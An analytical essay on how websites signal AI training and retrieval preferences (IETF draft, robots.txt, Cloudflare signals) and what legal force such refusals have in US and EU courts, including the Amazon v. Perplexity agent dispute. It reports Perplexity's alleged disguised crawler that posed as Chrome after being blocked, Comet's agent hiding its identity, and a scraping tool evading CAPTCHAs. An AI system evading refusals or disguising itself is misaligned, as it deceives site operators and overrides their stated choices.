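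Several statements may apply to one page. A companion draft would let sites put them in robots.txt or in the HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. For each category, one refusal in any statement makes the result disallowed. If there is no refusal, one permission makes it allowed, and otherwise it stays unknown. A hosting platform can therefore add a refusal to a photographer's page but can't cancel the photographer's own. If a single statement gives more than one value for a category, the last one applies, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` counts as permission. A contract that permits a use will usually override these statements.

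### Two statements worked through

Suppose a newspaper publishes `train-ai=n, search=y`. A search company may still train a ranking model on the newspaper's article "Snow Fall", because `train-ai` doesn't cover models used only for ranking. Even if it did, the permission for search would override the refusal. That override also lets the company train a generative model for use inside its search engine, perhaps to translate excerpts, but the company can't then put the model into a chatbot.

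The newspaper hasn't mentioned `ai-use`, so its preference on AI answers is unknown. A chatbot that fetches the article to answer a question doesn't violate any preference the newspaper has stated. Neither does an AI summary above search results, because `search` doesn't cover summaries.

In the second example, the newspaper's robots.txt contains `train-ai=y, search=y` for the whole site, but the HTTP header for "Snow Fall" contains `train-ai=n, ai-use=n`. The two conflict over training, so the refusal applies. The refusal of AI use appears only in the header and the permission for search only in robots.txt, so both also apply.

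| What happens to the article | `train-ai=n, search=y` | Robots.txt and header combined |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a chatbot's model on it | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| A search company trains a model used only for ranking | Allowed | Allowed |
| A search engine shows a link and a short excerpt | Allowed | Allowed |
| A chatbot finds the article and answers from it | Unknown | Disallowed |
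| A search engine puts an AI summary above its results | Unknown | Disallowed |
| A reader uploads the text to a chatbot | No category applies | No category applies |

### How retrieval left the draft and came back

Version 02 of the draft, from July 2025, already had an `ai-use` category. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) defined it as using assets as input to any trained AI or machine-learning model. That would have included automatic captioning, which the draft gave as a case where a disabled reader might override a refusal.

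Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) records the argument that followed. Open Future was close to the work, since Paul Keller, one of the draft's editors, belongs to it. Opponents said that as AI spread into ordinary software, the category would let publishers control almost any interaction with a public page, including uses that copyright had always left free. They did not trust the assurance that preferences were only requests, because lawmakers might later make them binding. Supporters replied that publishers most wanted control over these uses, that new business models depended on it, and that other formats already offered it. On 8 August the chairs, finding it "difficult to see a path to consensus", told the editors to remove the category.

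Keller and Thomson's version 03 of September 2025 therefore had no category for retrieval. Its `bots` category covered all automated processing and set the default for the narrower categories. A site could have used `bots` to refuse retrieval, but only by also refusing nearly every other automated use and then making an exception for search.

One of the output-based categories proposed in Zürich that October was called "AI output". According to Open Future, it covered using an asset to generate what a system presents to its clients, unless the client had supplied the asset. AI developers that also run search engines had argued for categories based on display, because these don't restrict a system's internal workings. The drafting team couldn't agree whether clients should include other programs as well as people.

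That disagreement grew in November. According to IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which is unofficial and written by AI, participants found the definition too broad and asked where an obligation ended once one agent had passed a page's content to another. An earlier call for final approval had failed, and the group considered itself "back to square one". The editors removed "AI output" and the category for all automated processing. Keller and Thomson's version 05, from December, kept only search and the production of foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

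Publishers tried again in Toronto in April 2026. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record their argument that crawling for retrieval was replacing search traffic, and that garbled answers, such as recipes combined from several sites, harmed the brands they credited. One participant objected that controlling what people do with information after publication goes against the basic bargain of the open web. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation that took part, complained that the meeting spent most of its time on search and set aside the more important question of AI input. EDRLab said it couldn't imagine the next draft without a term for AI input. However, versions 06 and 07 of Keller and Thomson's draft, dated 28 April and 19 August, covered only training and search.

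`ai-use` returned in version 08, after the group met in person at the end of August. The new definition is narrower than the 2025 one because it covers only generative models and excludes material that users provide themselves. These changes resolve much of the objection about captions and other reading aids. The objection still applies when someone's assistive software fetches a page and has a generative model describe it, unless the group decides that giving the page's address counts as providing the page.

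The objection to giving publishers new powers is serious, but sites can refuse retrieval even if the vocabulary leaves it out. They can block the crawler or the user-triggered program, which also cuts off the links and excerpts that most publishers want. A narrow `ai-use` category would probably lead to fewer blocked pages than having no category for retrieval.

*What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that discussions of AI use were still contentious on 4 November, after the category had returned. The definition of training is also less settled than it looks. A poll in Toronto favoured covering all AI models, and EDRLab believed the group had agreed to do so, but every version since has covered only generative models. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the group had already moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. It missed the second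 deadline too.

### A shared training opt-out and rival formats

At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared way to refuse training, without waiting for the working group. Kelley proposes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that a site write an ordinary robots.txt group but put a purpose on the user-agent line instead of a crawler's name. The allow and disallow rules below it work as usual. The proposal extends the idea behind Google-Extended to several companies, and much existing software can already read the format because it adds no new kind of line.

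Kelley works at Anthropic but submitted the proposal as an individual, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper, who heads the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, thinks it may still become the standard in practice because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027. She points out that it has no equivalent for search or AI answers, although two of the four companies run almost the entire web search market.

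The same group in robots.txt will have somewhat different effects at different companies. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that the signal covers the training of foundational generative models and that its existing crawler controls will remain. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply the signal to grounding in Gemini. A site that refuses training could therefore disappear from Gemini's grounded answers but stay in ChatGPT's. Rijo also reports that sites relying on Microsoft's NoArchive or NoCache tags will lose their AI opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

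Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for millions of websites, introduced its own content signals in September 2025. A site adds a line to robots.txt with preferences for `search`, `ai-input` and `ai-train`, where `ai-input` covers retrieval and grounding. *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) proposed the three categories to the IETF. For the more than 3.8 million domains whose robots.txt it manages, Cloudflare set `search` to yes and `ai-train` to no but left `ai-input` blank, so most of those site owners have stated no preference about AI answers, as in the first example above. The IETF format doesn't recognize Cloudflare's values, `yes` and `no`, so a site that copied them into an IETF statement would express no preference.

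Really Simple Licensing, another format, lets a publisher attach licence terms, including a price, to its pages. EDRLab notes that this format distinguishes using a page as AI input from putting it in an AI index, a distinction the IETF draft doesn't make. The TDM Reservation Protocol, developed at the web standards body W3C, has a simple flag for reserving text and data mining rights under EU law. Publishers can embed the flag in an e-book, a PDF or a video, so that, unlike a line in robots.txt, it stays with the file when someone copies it elsewhere.

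Another proposal before the IETF would let sites limit what a service displays, such as the length of an excerpt or the use of images. As of July 2026, the IETF listed it among the group's documents as a candidate for adoption. Publishers could check whether a service follows these limits by looking at what it displays.

### Which programs comply

Studies from 2025 found that training crawlers obeyed robots.txt more often than programs that fetch pages for AI search and assistants. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu et al., 2025) found that most AI crawlers run by large companies respected the file. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was an exception. Most of the tested crawlers that served AI assistants did not respect robots.txt.

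Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about retrieval in *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*. They changed the robots.txt rules on websites at their own university and tracked 130 self-declared bots in the server logs for 40 days. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Traffic to one university may not be typical of traffic to news sites, however.

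TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% at the end of 2024. The figure combines requests for training and retrieval. It could also rise without any change in the bots' behaviour, because the same visits would break more rules as more sites added refusals.

Cloudflare ran the most direct test of retrieval in August 2025. It registered new domains that no search engine had listed, closed them to all automated programs in robots.txt and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers contained details from the closed pages. Cloudflare said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared programs, Perplexity sent others that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and that requests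 made for users are not crawling. The second reply disputes whether robots.txt should apply, not whether Perplexity read the closed pages. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells tools for blocking bots, but other researchers could easily repeat the test.

ChatGPT passed the same test, as its user-triggered program read robots.txt and stopped. In December 2025, however, OpenAI changed its documentation to say the file might not apply to that program, so the August result is poor evidence of how ChatGPT behaves now.

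All of these studies measured requests, which a site can see in its server logs. The IETF's preferences and the shared training signal concern how content is used after it is fetched, which the logs don't show. Outsiders can sometimes catch a violation of `ai-use=n` by asking a chatbot about a page it shouldn't use, much as Cloudflare did. To catch a violation in training, they would usually need the developer's records.

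## What legal force a site's refusal has

A site still needs a legal claim against a company whose chatbot uses a page closed in robots.txt. The file is neither a law nor a contract, so its legal effect depends on rules that lawmakers and judges wrote for other purposes. In US copyright law, it can be evidence of whether an owner agreed to copying. Sites have also tried to enforce refusals through the ban on breaking digital locks and their terms of use. EU law comes closest to making a refusal binding in itself, but only against text and data mining, and European courts disagree about the form the refusal must take.

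### Silence as consent

US courts find an implied licence to copy when the owner's conduct would reasonably lead the other side to infer consent. OpenAI uses this as its fallback defence of Browse, arguing that even if the copying wasn't fair use, publishers allowed it until they blocked it.

The implied-licence argument comes from *Field v. Google* (2006), decided by the US District Court for the District of Nevada. Blake Field, a lawyer, sued Google for showing saved copies of his web pages through "Cached" links in its search results. Scrivener's Error (2006), a law blog, quotes the judge's finding that Field set out to manufacture a claim in the hope of making money. Field had written a robots.txt file that invited every crawler, and had left out a "no-archive" tag that he knew would remove the cached links. The judge held that Google could reasonably interpret this choice as a licence.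 According to Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines Part II* (2008), he added that the tag was a well-known industry standard and that Google couldn't contact every site owner. The court also accepted Google's other defences, including fair use, so Google would have won without the licence.

In 2008 a Pennsylvania judge followed *Field* when a writer named Parker sued Yahoo and Microsoft over similar copies. She wrote that silence may amount to a licence, "especially where the plaintiff knows of the defendant’s use and encourages it" (quoted by Out-Law). But she let part of Parker's claim continue because the companies had allegedly kept showing his pages after he sued. An owner who has received nothing in return for an implied licence can withdraw it, and suing may be enough.

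OpenAI's case depends on how long the Times took to block its browsing agent. OpenAI announced Browse in March 2023, named the agent ChatGPT-User and said it would obey robots.txt. PPC Land reports that Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, nine days after it appeared. The Times waited nearly a year before blocking the agent. In April 2024 it added what OpenAI calls a hard block, in which its server rejects the agent's requests. The Intercept had blocked the agent in January 2024. OpenAI also cites a Reuters Institute finding that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking its crawlers by the end of 2023.

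These dates are good evidence that the Times knew how to refuse, but weaker evidence that it agreed. The newspaper sued in December 2023, so under the Pennsylvania judge's reasoning, any licence would probably have ended months before the hard block. The publishers say they also objected through their terms of use. According to PayAuthors, they argue that copyright is not an "opt out" regime, so a copier must get permission whether or not the owner keeps refusing.

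They have a precedent from Judge Stein's own court, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, which decided *AP v. Meltwater* in 2013. Meltwater scraped news sites and sent its subscribers excerpts that matched their search terms. It argued that the Associated Press had licensed this by not using robots.txt to stop it. *AP wins key copyright action* (2013), by AP's law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the court rejected the argument because it would make owners police the use of their work. Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* quotes the court's further objection that such a licence would cover every crawler, including those whose uses are "hidden within closed, subscriber systems". Techdirt feared that the reasoning would make it harder to run an ordinary search engine. A search engine can still rely on fair use,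 though, as Google did successfully against Field.

OpenAI replies in a footnote that Meltwater had offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, so the court assumed that the file could only allow or forbid all crawling. Because OpenAI names its agents separately, a site can allow one purpose and refuse another. That is a fair answer on the technical point, but a publisher would still have to learn of every AI company's new agents and block each one in time, which is the burden the court refused to place on AP. Chatbot answers are also as hard for publishers to see as Meltwater's reports were.

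Neither precedent binds Stein, who does not seem to have ruled on the argument as of early December 2026. *Meltwater* is closer to Browse on its facts, since both services collect news to inform their own customers. OpenAI's argument is strongest against a publisher that demonstrably knew about ChatGPT-User, and only for copies made before that publisher objected. It is weaker for recent copies because OpenAI has said since December 2025 that robots.txt may not apply to this agent, so an owner's silence in that file is weak evidence of consent.

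OpenAI raises the implied licence defence only for Browse. The defence would be much harder to use for training, because OpenAI introduced its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, after releasing GPT-4. Publishers couldn't have refused a crawler that OpenAI hadn't yet announced, and much of the training text came through Common Crawl anyway.

### Requests and barriers

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The encryption on a DVD is the classic example. Someone injured by a violation can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so the operator of an automated system could owe a huge sum.

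Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, tried to use this law against OpenAI. It said that GPTBot had copied its articles even though its sites' robots.txt files disallowed the crawler. On 15 December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed the claim for two reasons. First, a robots.txt file doesn't control access, because a crawler can open the page without supplying a password or doing anything else. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Second, ignoring an instruction isn't circumvention, which requires something like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

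Ziff Davis had cited a 2007 case in which another court treated a robots.txt file as an access control. That case involved the Wayback Machine, which archived old web pages and complied with such files, so the file kept users from seeing the archived site. The judge in that case had warned against applying the finding to robots.txt in general.

Before Stein dismissed the claim, Ziff Davis had asked to file a stronger version of its complaint, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. On 18 December Stein refused. Even if the allegations were true, he reasoned, the file would stop a bot only if the bot's maker had chosen to obey it, so a developer's promise to respect robots.txt doesn't make the file an access control. Ziff Davis could still pursue its ordinary copyright claim over the copies.

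A barrier that acts on the visitor has a different legal status. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the same court, allowed most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi to proceed. Reddit, an online discussion forum, licenses its posts to Google, which shows excerpts in search results. Google protects its results pages with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to keep out automated visitors. Reddit alleges that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard by imitating human users, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect excerpts of Reddit posts for its answers. In its original complaint, Reddit (2025) said that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

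The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person may read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only a home's residents. He also held that Perplexity could itself be liable for circumvention, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the searches. He dismissed a claim under a separate provision on tools that defeat copying controls, since SearchGuard doesn't limit what people do with a page once they have it. The decision concerns only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Reddit must still prove them.

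Google has had less success with its suit against SerpApi in California. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's claims, permanently for results that contain no copyrighted material. The law protects measures that operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google hadn't described the licences that might have given it that authority. Reddit, by contrast, had alleged specific terms requiring Google to protect Reddit's content. Google amended its complaint, and in August SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss the new version too, arguing that it still didn't quote the agreements. A site that depends on another company's barrier should therefore have a contract that requires the barrier. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*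 gives similar advice.

This law treats training and retrieval alike, because the violation is getting past the barrier, however the page is used afterwards. Stein's reasoning about GPTBot would also apply to ChatGPT-User, and Reddit's theory about Perplexity would also apply to a company collecting training data. US appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. If no connection is required, an AI company could have a good fair use defence for its copies and still be liable for how it obtained them. Engelmayer didn't have to settle this question, because he found a sufficient connection in Reddit's case.

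### Terms of use

Many sites forbid scraping or AI use in their terms. A program can't agree to a contract, so US courts consider what the people operating it knew and did. Operators who create an account and click "I agree" are usually bound. Terms linked at the bottom of a page generally bind only visitors who knew of them or had clear enough notice, and who then kept using the site.

A company can learn a site's terms through repeated automated visits. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the appeals court in New York held a company to terms that appeared after each of its robot's daily queries. Verio admitted that it knew the terms, and it kept returning for more data. A publisher can create similar evidence of knowledge by sending its terms to an AI company and recording later visits. By contrast, a California judge ruled in 2024 that Meta's terms did not prohibit the data company Bright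 Data from scraping public pages while logged out.

Even a valid contract may be unenforceable if it merely duplicates copyright. Federal law displaces a state-law claim that concerns copyrightable material and asserts a right equivalent to copyright, unless the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind. Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on this ground. Ziff Davis said it was complaining about the "use" of its articles in training, but Stein considered that equivalent to a copyright claim. Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims for the same reason, but let a conspiracy claim continue because it rested on an agreement to circumvent.

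Courts disagree about whether copyright law preempts claims for breach of a site's terms. Some treat the promise itself as the extra element that lets a contract claim proceed, because a promise binds only the person who made it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Genius, a site that publishes song lyrics, claimed that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it was in substance a copyright complaint. Genius couldn't bring a copyright claim instead, because it didn't own the lyrics. Forums have the same problem with most of their posts, which belong to their users.

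A promise that covers more than copying is more likely to be enforceable. In 2012 the same appeals court upheld a claim based on a promise to pay for an idea, because copyright gives nobody a right to payment for ideas. Terms that require a visitor to limit its requests or delete posts that users have removed could also impose duties that copyright doesn't. Reddit's June 2025 suit against Anthropic, which is based on contract and other state-law claims, will test part of this.

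A site can write separate terms for training and for AI answers, but a court would probably apply the same displacement rule to both. The two differ more in practice, because training data often comes from a third party that never passed on the site's terms. The publishers suing OpenAI point out that Common Crawl's terms require its users to respect the terms of the sites it copied. A page fetched live for an AI answer comes straight from the publisher, so the publisher can at least show who visited.

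### Reserving rights in the EU

Refusal has a clearer legal effect in the EU. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits commercial mining of a work unless the rightsholder has validly reserved that right. A company that mines a reserved work infringes copyright unless another exception applies, even if it bypassed no barrier and agreed to no terms. Most of the litigation has been about what makes a reservation valid.

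In the leading case, LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke while compiling a public dataset of more than 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. The photograph came from a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading and scraping. A Hamburg court rejected Kneschke's claim in 2024 because LAION was mining for scientific research, which rightholders can't refuse. The judges suggested, without having to decide, that the agency's terms might count as machine-readable because language models can understand ordinary text.

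On 10 December 2025 Hamburg's Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION but rejected that suggestion, as Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains. It held that a machine must be able to interpret the words, not just read them, so that an automated process leaves the work out. The agency's terms failed this test, partly because they didn't mention mining and software would have had to work out whether they covered it. heise online's *AI Training* adds that the miner must prove it respected any reservation, but the rightholder must first provide one in the right form. HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

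The court applied its test to the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the result would be the same for a copy made in 2025, when language models could interpret such terms. A developer whose software can summarise a contract would find it hard to argue that the software can't recognise the words "no scraping". But running a model over every site's legal pages takes much more computation than checking one short file, and the model may misread them.

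Other courts have disagreed about the form a reservation must take. In late 2024 a court in Amsterdam required one that automated systems could detect and process in practice, but it didn't require a particular standard. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping that appeared on an ordinary web page setting out a site's data policy. Neither case involved AI training. Until a higher court decides, robots.txt or another standard signal is safer than prose alone.

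None of these rulings settles whether a reservation covers an AI answer. The Hamburg case comes closest, because LAION gave its copy of the photograph to an already trained model to check whether the description matched the picture, without using the copy to change any model's weights. The court accepted this as mining but, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) notes, left open whether the later training of generative models also qualifies. The ruling supports the view that a model can mine a work without being trained on it. But unlike LAION's check, a chatbot's answer may replace the article it draws on.

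The uncertainty over whether retrieval counts as mining matters less for a site that has validly reserved all mining, because Article 4 wouldn't permit a chatbot's copies either way. It matters most for sites that have reserved nothing or have refused only training. Those sites would be better off if retrieval were not mining, because Article 4 would then not permit the copies even without a reservation.

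### A site that blocked only GPTBot

Suppose a regional newspaper with readers in the US and Germany closed its site to GPTBot in August 2023. Its robots.txt file has never named ChatGPT-User and has no rule for unnamed crawlers. A footer link leads to terms that forbid automated copying. In June 2025, a user asks ChatGPT why a local factory is closing. ChatGPT-User fetches the newspaper's article, and ChatGPT answers from it.

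In a US court, the GPTBot rule would help OpenAI's implied licence defence for this copy, because it shows that the newspaper knew how to refuse an OpenAI program. OpenAI could say that the newspaper chose to refuse only training. The newspaper could answer that it had never heard of ChatGPT-User, or that its terms already refused permission. If OpenAI couldn't prove that the newspaper knew about the agent, *Field* would be a weak precedent for the defence, because Field knew which use he was allowing. OpenAI could still argue fair use.

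The newspaper would have no circumvention claim, because ChatGPT-User didn't bypass a barrier. Listing ChatGPT-User in robots.txt wouldn't have changed that. The newspaper might have had a claim if its site had tested visitors and blocked automated ones, and the agent had evaded the block. Whether evading a block also breaks computer-access law is a separate question. The contract claim would also be weak unless the newspaper could show that OpenAI knew the terms. Even then, a New York court might treat it as essentially a copyright claim.

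In Germany, the GPTBot rule is a machine-readable refusal that OpenAI's training crawler can act on automatically. Another developer could argue that the rule wasn't addressed to it. For the June 2025 fetch, the newspaper's position depends on whether retrieval is mining. If it is, OpenAI could argue that nobody had reserved this use and that Article 4 allowed the internal copy, though not the display of protected text in the answer. The footer terms might then count as a reservation, since a German court could find them machine-readable by 2025. If retrieval isn't mining, the lack of a rule against the fetch doesn't give OpenAI permission.

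The newspaper can still add ChatGPT-User to its robots.txt file, which would make it much harder to claim that it had consented to later visits. OpenAI no longer promises that the agent will obey the file, so the newspaper would also need a server block to be reasonably sure of stopping it. If OpenAI later trained a model on the June 2025 conversation, including the fetched article, the 2023 refusal would be strong evidence that the newspaper had never agreed to that use.

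## Agents that browse and act for a user

OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each of its visits. AI companies now make the same argument for agents that read dozens of pages or shop in a customer's account, saying that an agent is the user's browser and may go wherever the user may. Website operators such as Amazon reply that an agent is a company's automated service, so the rules for automated programs apply. In August 2026, a US appeals court sided with the AI company Perplexity against Amazon. The ruling covers only computer-access law and may not protect agents that run on a company's own servers.

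### Two arguments about who is visiting

The browser argument has three premises:

1. A person may read any page that a site will show them, with whatever software they choose.
2. An agent opens pages only because a person has asked for something, and it works for that person.
3. It makes no difference to who is visiting how much of the work the software does.

If all three premises are true, a rule against crawlers doesn't apply to an agent, just as it doesn't apply to Firefox. People already read the web through ad blockers, translation tools and screen readers without asking each site's permission. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity against Amazon. Traffic data partly support the second premise. Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User's requests rose and fell in a daily cycle in July 2025, as they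 would if people were prompting them.

The service argument also has three premises:

1. A site may admit people and refuse automated programs, or admit the programs on different terms.
2. An AI company writes the agent, runs the model that directs it and determines how it selects pages.
3. A user can't grant a permission that belongs to the site.

On this view, the company needs the site's permission even if the user asked for the visit. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports that Amazon compares Perplexity to a burglar in its complaint, saying that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful. Sites also have practical reasons to treat programs differently from people, since a program can request pages much faster and doesn't look at advertisements.

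Both arguments concern access to a page. Even if an agent is allowed to open an article, copyright law may still restrict the answer it writes from that article.

### From a pasted article to a purchase

Suppose the newspaper that published "Snow Fall" uses robots.txt to disallow all automated programs on its site. A user can involve an AI system in several ways, which differ in how much the system has to decide.

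| Request | What the user chooses | What the system chooses | Better argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes in an article | The exact text | Nothing | Browser |
| Gives a link | The page | Nothing | Browser |
| Asks a question | The subject | Search terms and a few pages | Unclear |
| Asks for a report from fifty sources | The subject and rough scale | Pages, and which links to follow | Service |
| Schedules a daily digest | The subject and the time | Pages, every day | Service |
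| Sends an agent to log in and buy | The shop, the account and usually the product | The clicks, and sometimes the product | Browser for the user's authority, service for the shop's conditions |

When a user pastes a newspaper article into an assistant, no program visits the newspaper's site, so a rule about automated visitors doesn't apply. The service argument would be implausible here, because it would let a site control which software people use on text they already have. The result is the same for usage preferences under the IETF's draft, whose `ai-use` category excludes material "directly provided by the user".

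Keller and Thomson note that the working group still has to decide whether "direct" includes giving the system a link to a page. The reader has chosen the article, which is a good reason to include links, and it seems odd to forbid the system from fetching text that the reader could copy and paste in. However, with a link, the newspaper sends its page to a company's server, which may keep a copy. A rule that covered every address a user supplied would also cover a list of 5,000 links generated by another program, so a better rule would cover pages that a person has individually picked out. Even then, the newspaper could use robots.txt to ask the program not to fetch the page, because `ai-use` concerns only what happens to the page afterwards.

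The browser argument justifies an agent accessing only what its user is allowed to access, so it can't justify bypassing a paywall for someone who doesn't subscribe.

When a user asks a question without naming a page, such as how many people were on the slope at Tunnel Creek, the system chooses which search results to open, which used to be the reader's job. The user may never learn the names of some of the sites it visited, so it is hard to argue that the user visited them. Yet opening three results is roughly what the user would have done without AI. Ordinary browsers also sometimes load pages in advance when they predict the user will click on them, so automatic page requests don't by themselves make a browser a crawler.

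The argument that an agent is just a browser becomes implausible when a user asks for a report drawing on fifty sources. To find fifty useful sources, an agent might open 200 pages in a few minutes, many by following links from other pages. Martijn Koster's early documentation for robots.txt excluded ordinary browsers from its definition of a robot because a person operates them and they don't automatically retrieve linked pages. An agent that follows links on its own fits that definition. If 1,000 people requested such reports, sites would have to serve 200,000 pages. Limiting how fast agents may request pages would deal with the load without stopping anyone's research.

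An agent that checks twenty sites every morning to compile a digest makes 7,300 visits a year from one instruction, including on days when nobody reads the digest. Feed readers have worked this way for decades, but sites publish feeds so that programs will collect them. If 100,000 people want the same digest, the company can visit each site 100,000 times a day or visit once and share the copy. Sharing puts much less load on the sites, but it is also what a crawler does. A company that relied on the argument that its agent is like the user's browser would have to choose the more wasteful method to stay consistent.

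When an agent makes a purchase, the user's authority is specific again. The account belongs to the customer, who has chosen the shop and will pay the bill, so the browser argument is stronger here than for the fifty-source report. The shop also has better reasons to object, because the agent uses a password and places orders, and hidden text on a page might cause it to buy the wrong thing. The service argument is too broad if it lets a shop ban every tool a customer uses, since password managers also log in for people. But customers usually accept a shop's terms when they open an account, and using an agent doesn't release them from those terms.

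### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of reading sites that had refused it. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, says customers had complained that Perplexity could still obtain their content after they disallowed its two declared programs in robots.txt and blocked them at the network level. The team applied both measures to new domains closed to all automated programs, then asked Perplexity questions about those specific websites. Perplexity described their pages.

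After Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared programs, another program posed as Chrome and used changing internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from a declared program. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised program too, Perplexity drew on other sites and its answers became less specific, which is good evidence that the earlier details had come from the closed pages.

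ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt in the same test. When Corral and colleagues removed the rule but returned a block page, ChatGPT again stopped without sending another program.

Storyboard18's *Cloudflare accuses AI startup Perplexity of bypassing anti-scraping rules* reports that Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said that its screenshots didn't show any access to content. Perplexity later said that most of the disguised traffic came from other customers of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If so, Perplexity made at most 1.5% of the requests that Cloudflare attributed to it.

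Perplexity's explanation could seriously undermine Cloudflare's estimate of the traffic, but it does little to explain the test results. The domains were new and unlisted, so hardly anyone else had a reason to visit them when Cloudflare asked Perplexity about them, and any requests Perplexity sent through BrowserBase were still its own.

Perplexity also said that users had prompted its traffic, and the test partly supports this. Cloudflare's staff asked about each domain, so the answers don't show that Perplexity was collecting pages in bulk. But the browser argument doesn't justify the disguise, because a company that believes its agent may visit as the user's browser can argue this under the agent's own name. If the company changes the name after a refusal, the site can't decide whether to admit the agent.

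### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. A company that sues under the provision Amazon used must also show at least $5,000 in losses within a year. California has a similar statute.

The law protects accounts much better than public pages. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered hiQ's collection of public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had objected. The court thought this probably wasn't access without authorization, because anyone could see the profiles. On that reasoning, an agent that evades a newspaper's block to read a free article probably doesn't break this law, though it may break the law on digital locks. A trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's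 user agreement.

For pages behind a password, Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures used passwords its users had given it to let them manage several social networks in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit allowed Facebook to revoke the company's access despite its users' consent. Access after Facebook's cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which may turn that person away even though the friend has agreed.

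Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had once agreed to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies settled on terms. Amazon said that it noticed Comet's agent there in August 2025 and that Perplexity had tried to hide the agent by identifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon sued Perplexity in California on 4 November.

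The Chrome label is less misleading on Comet than on the program Cloudflare found. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* explains that Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, and appears to request pages from the user's own computer, so its requests carry Chrome's name and come from a home internet address. Amazon's better complaint is that these requests don't reveal that software is choosing the clicks.

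On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

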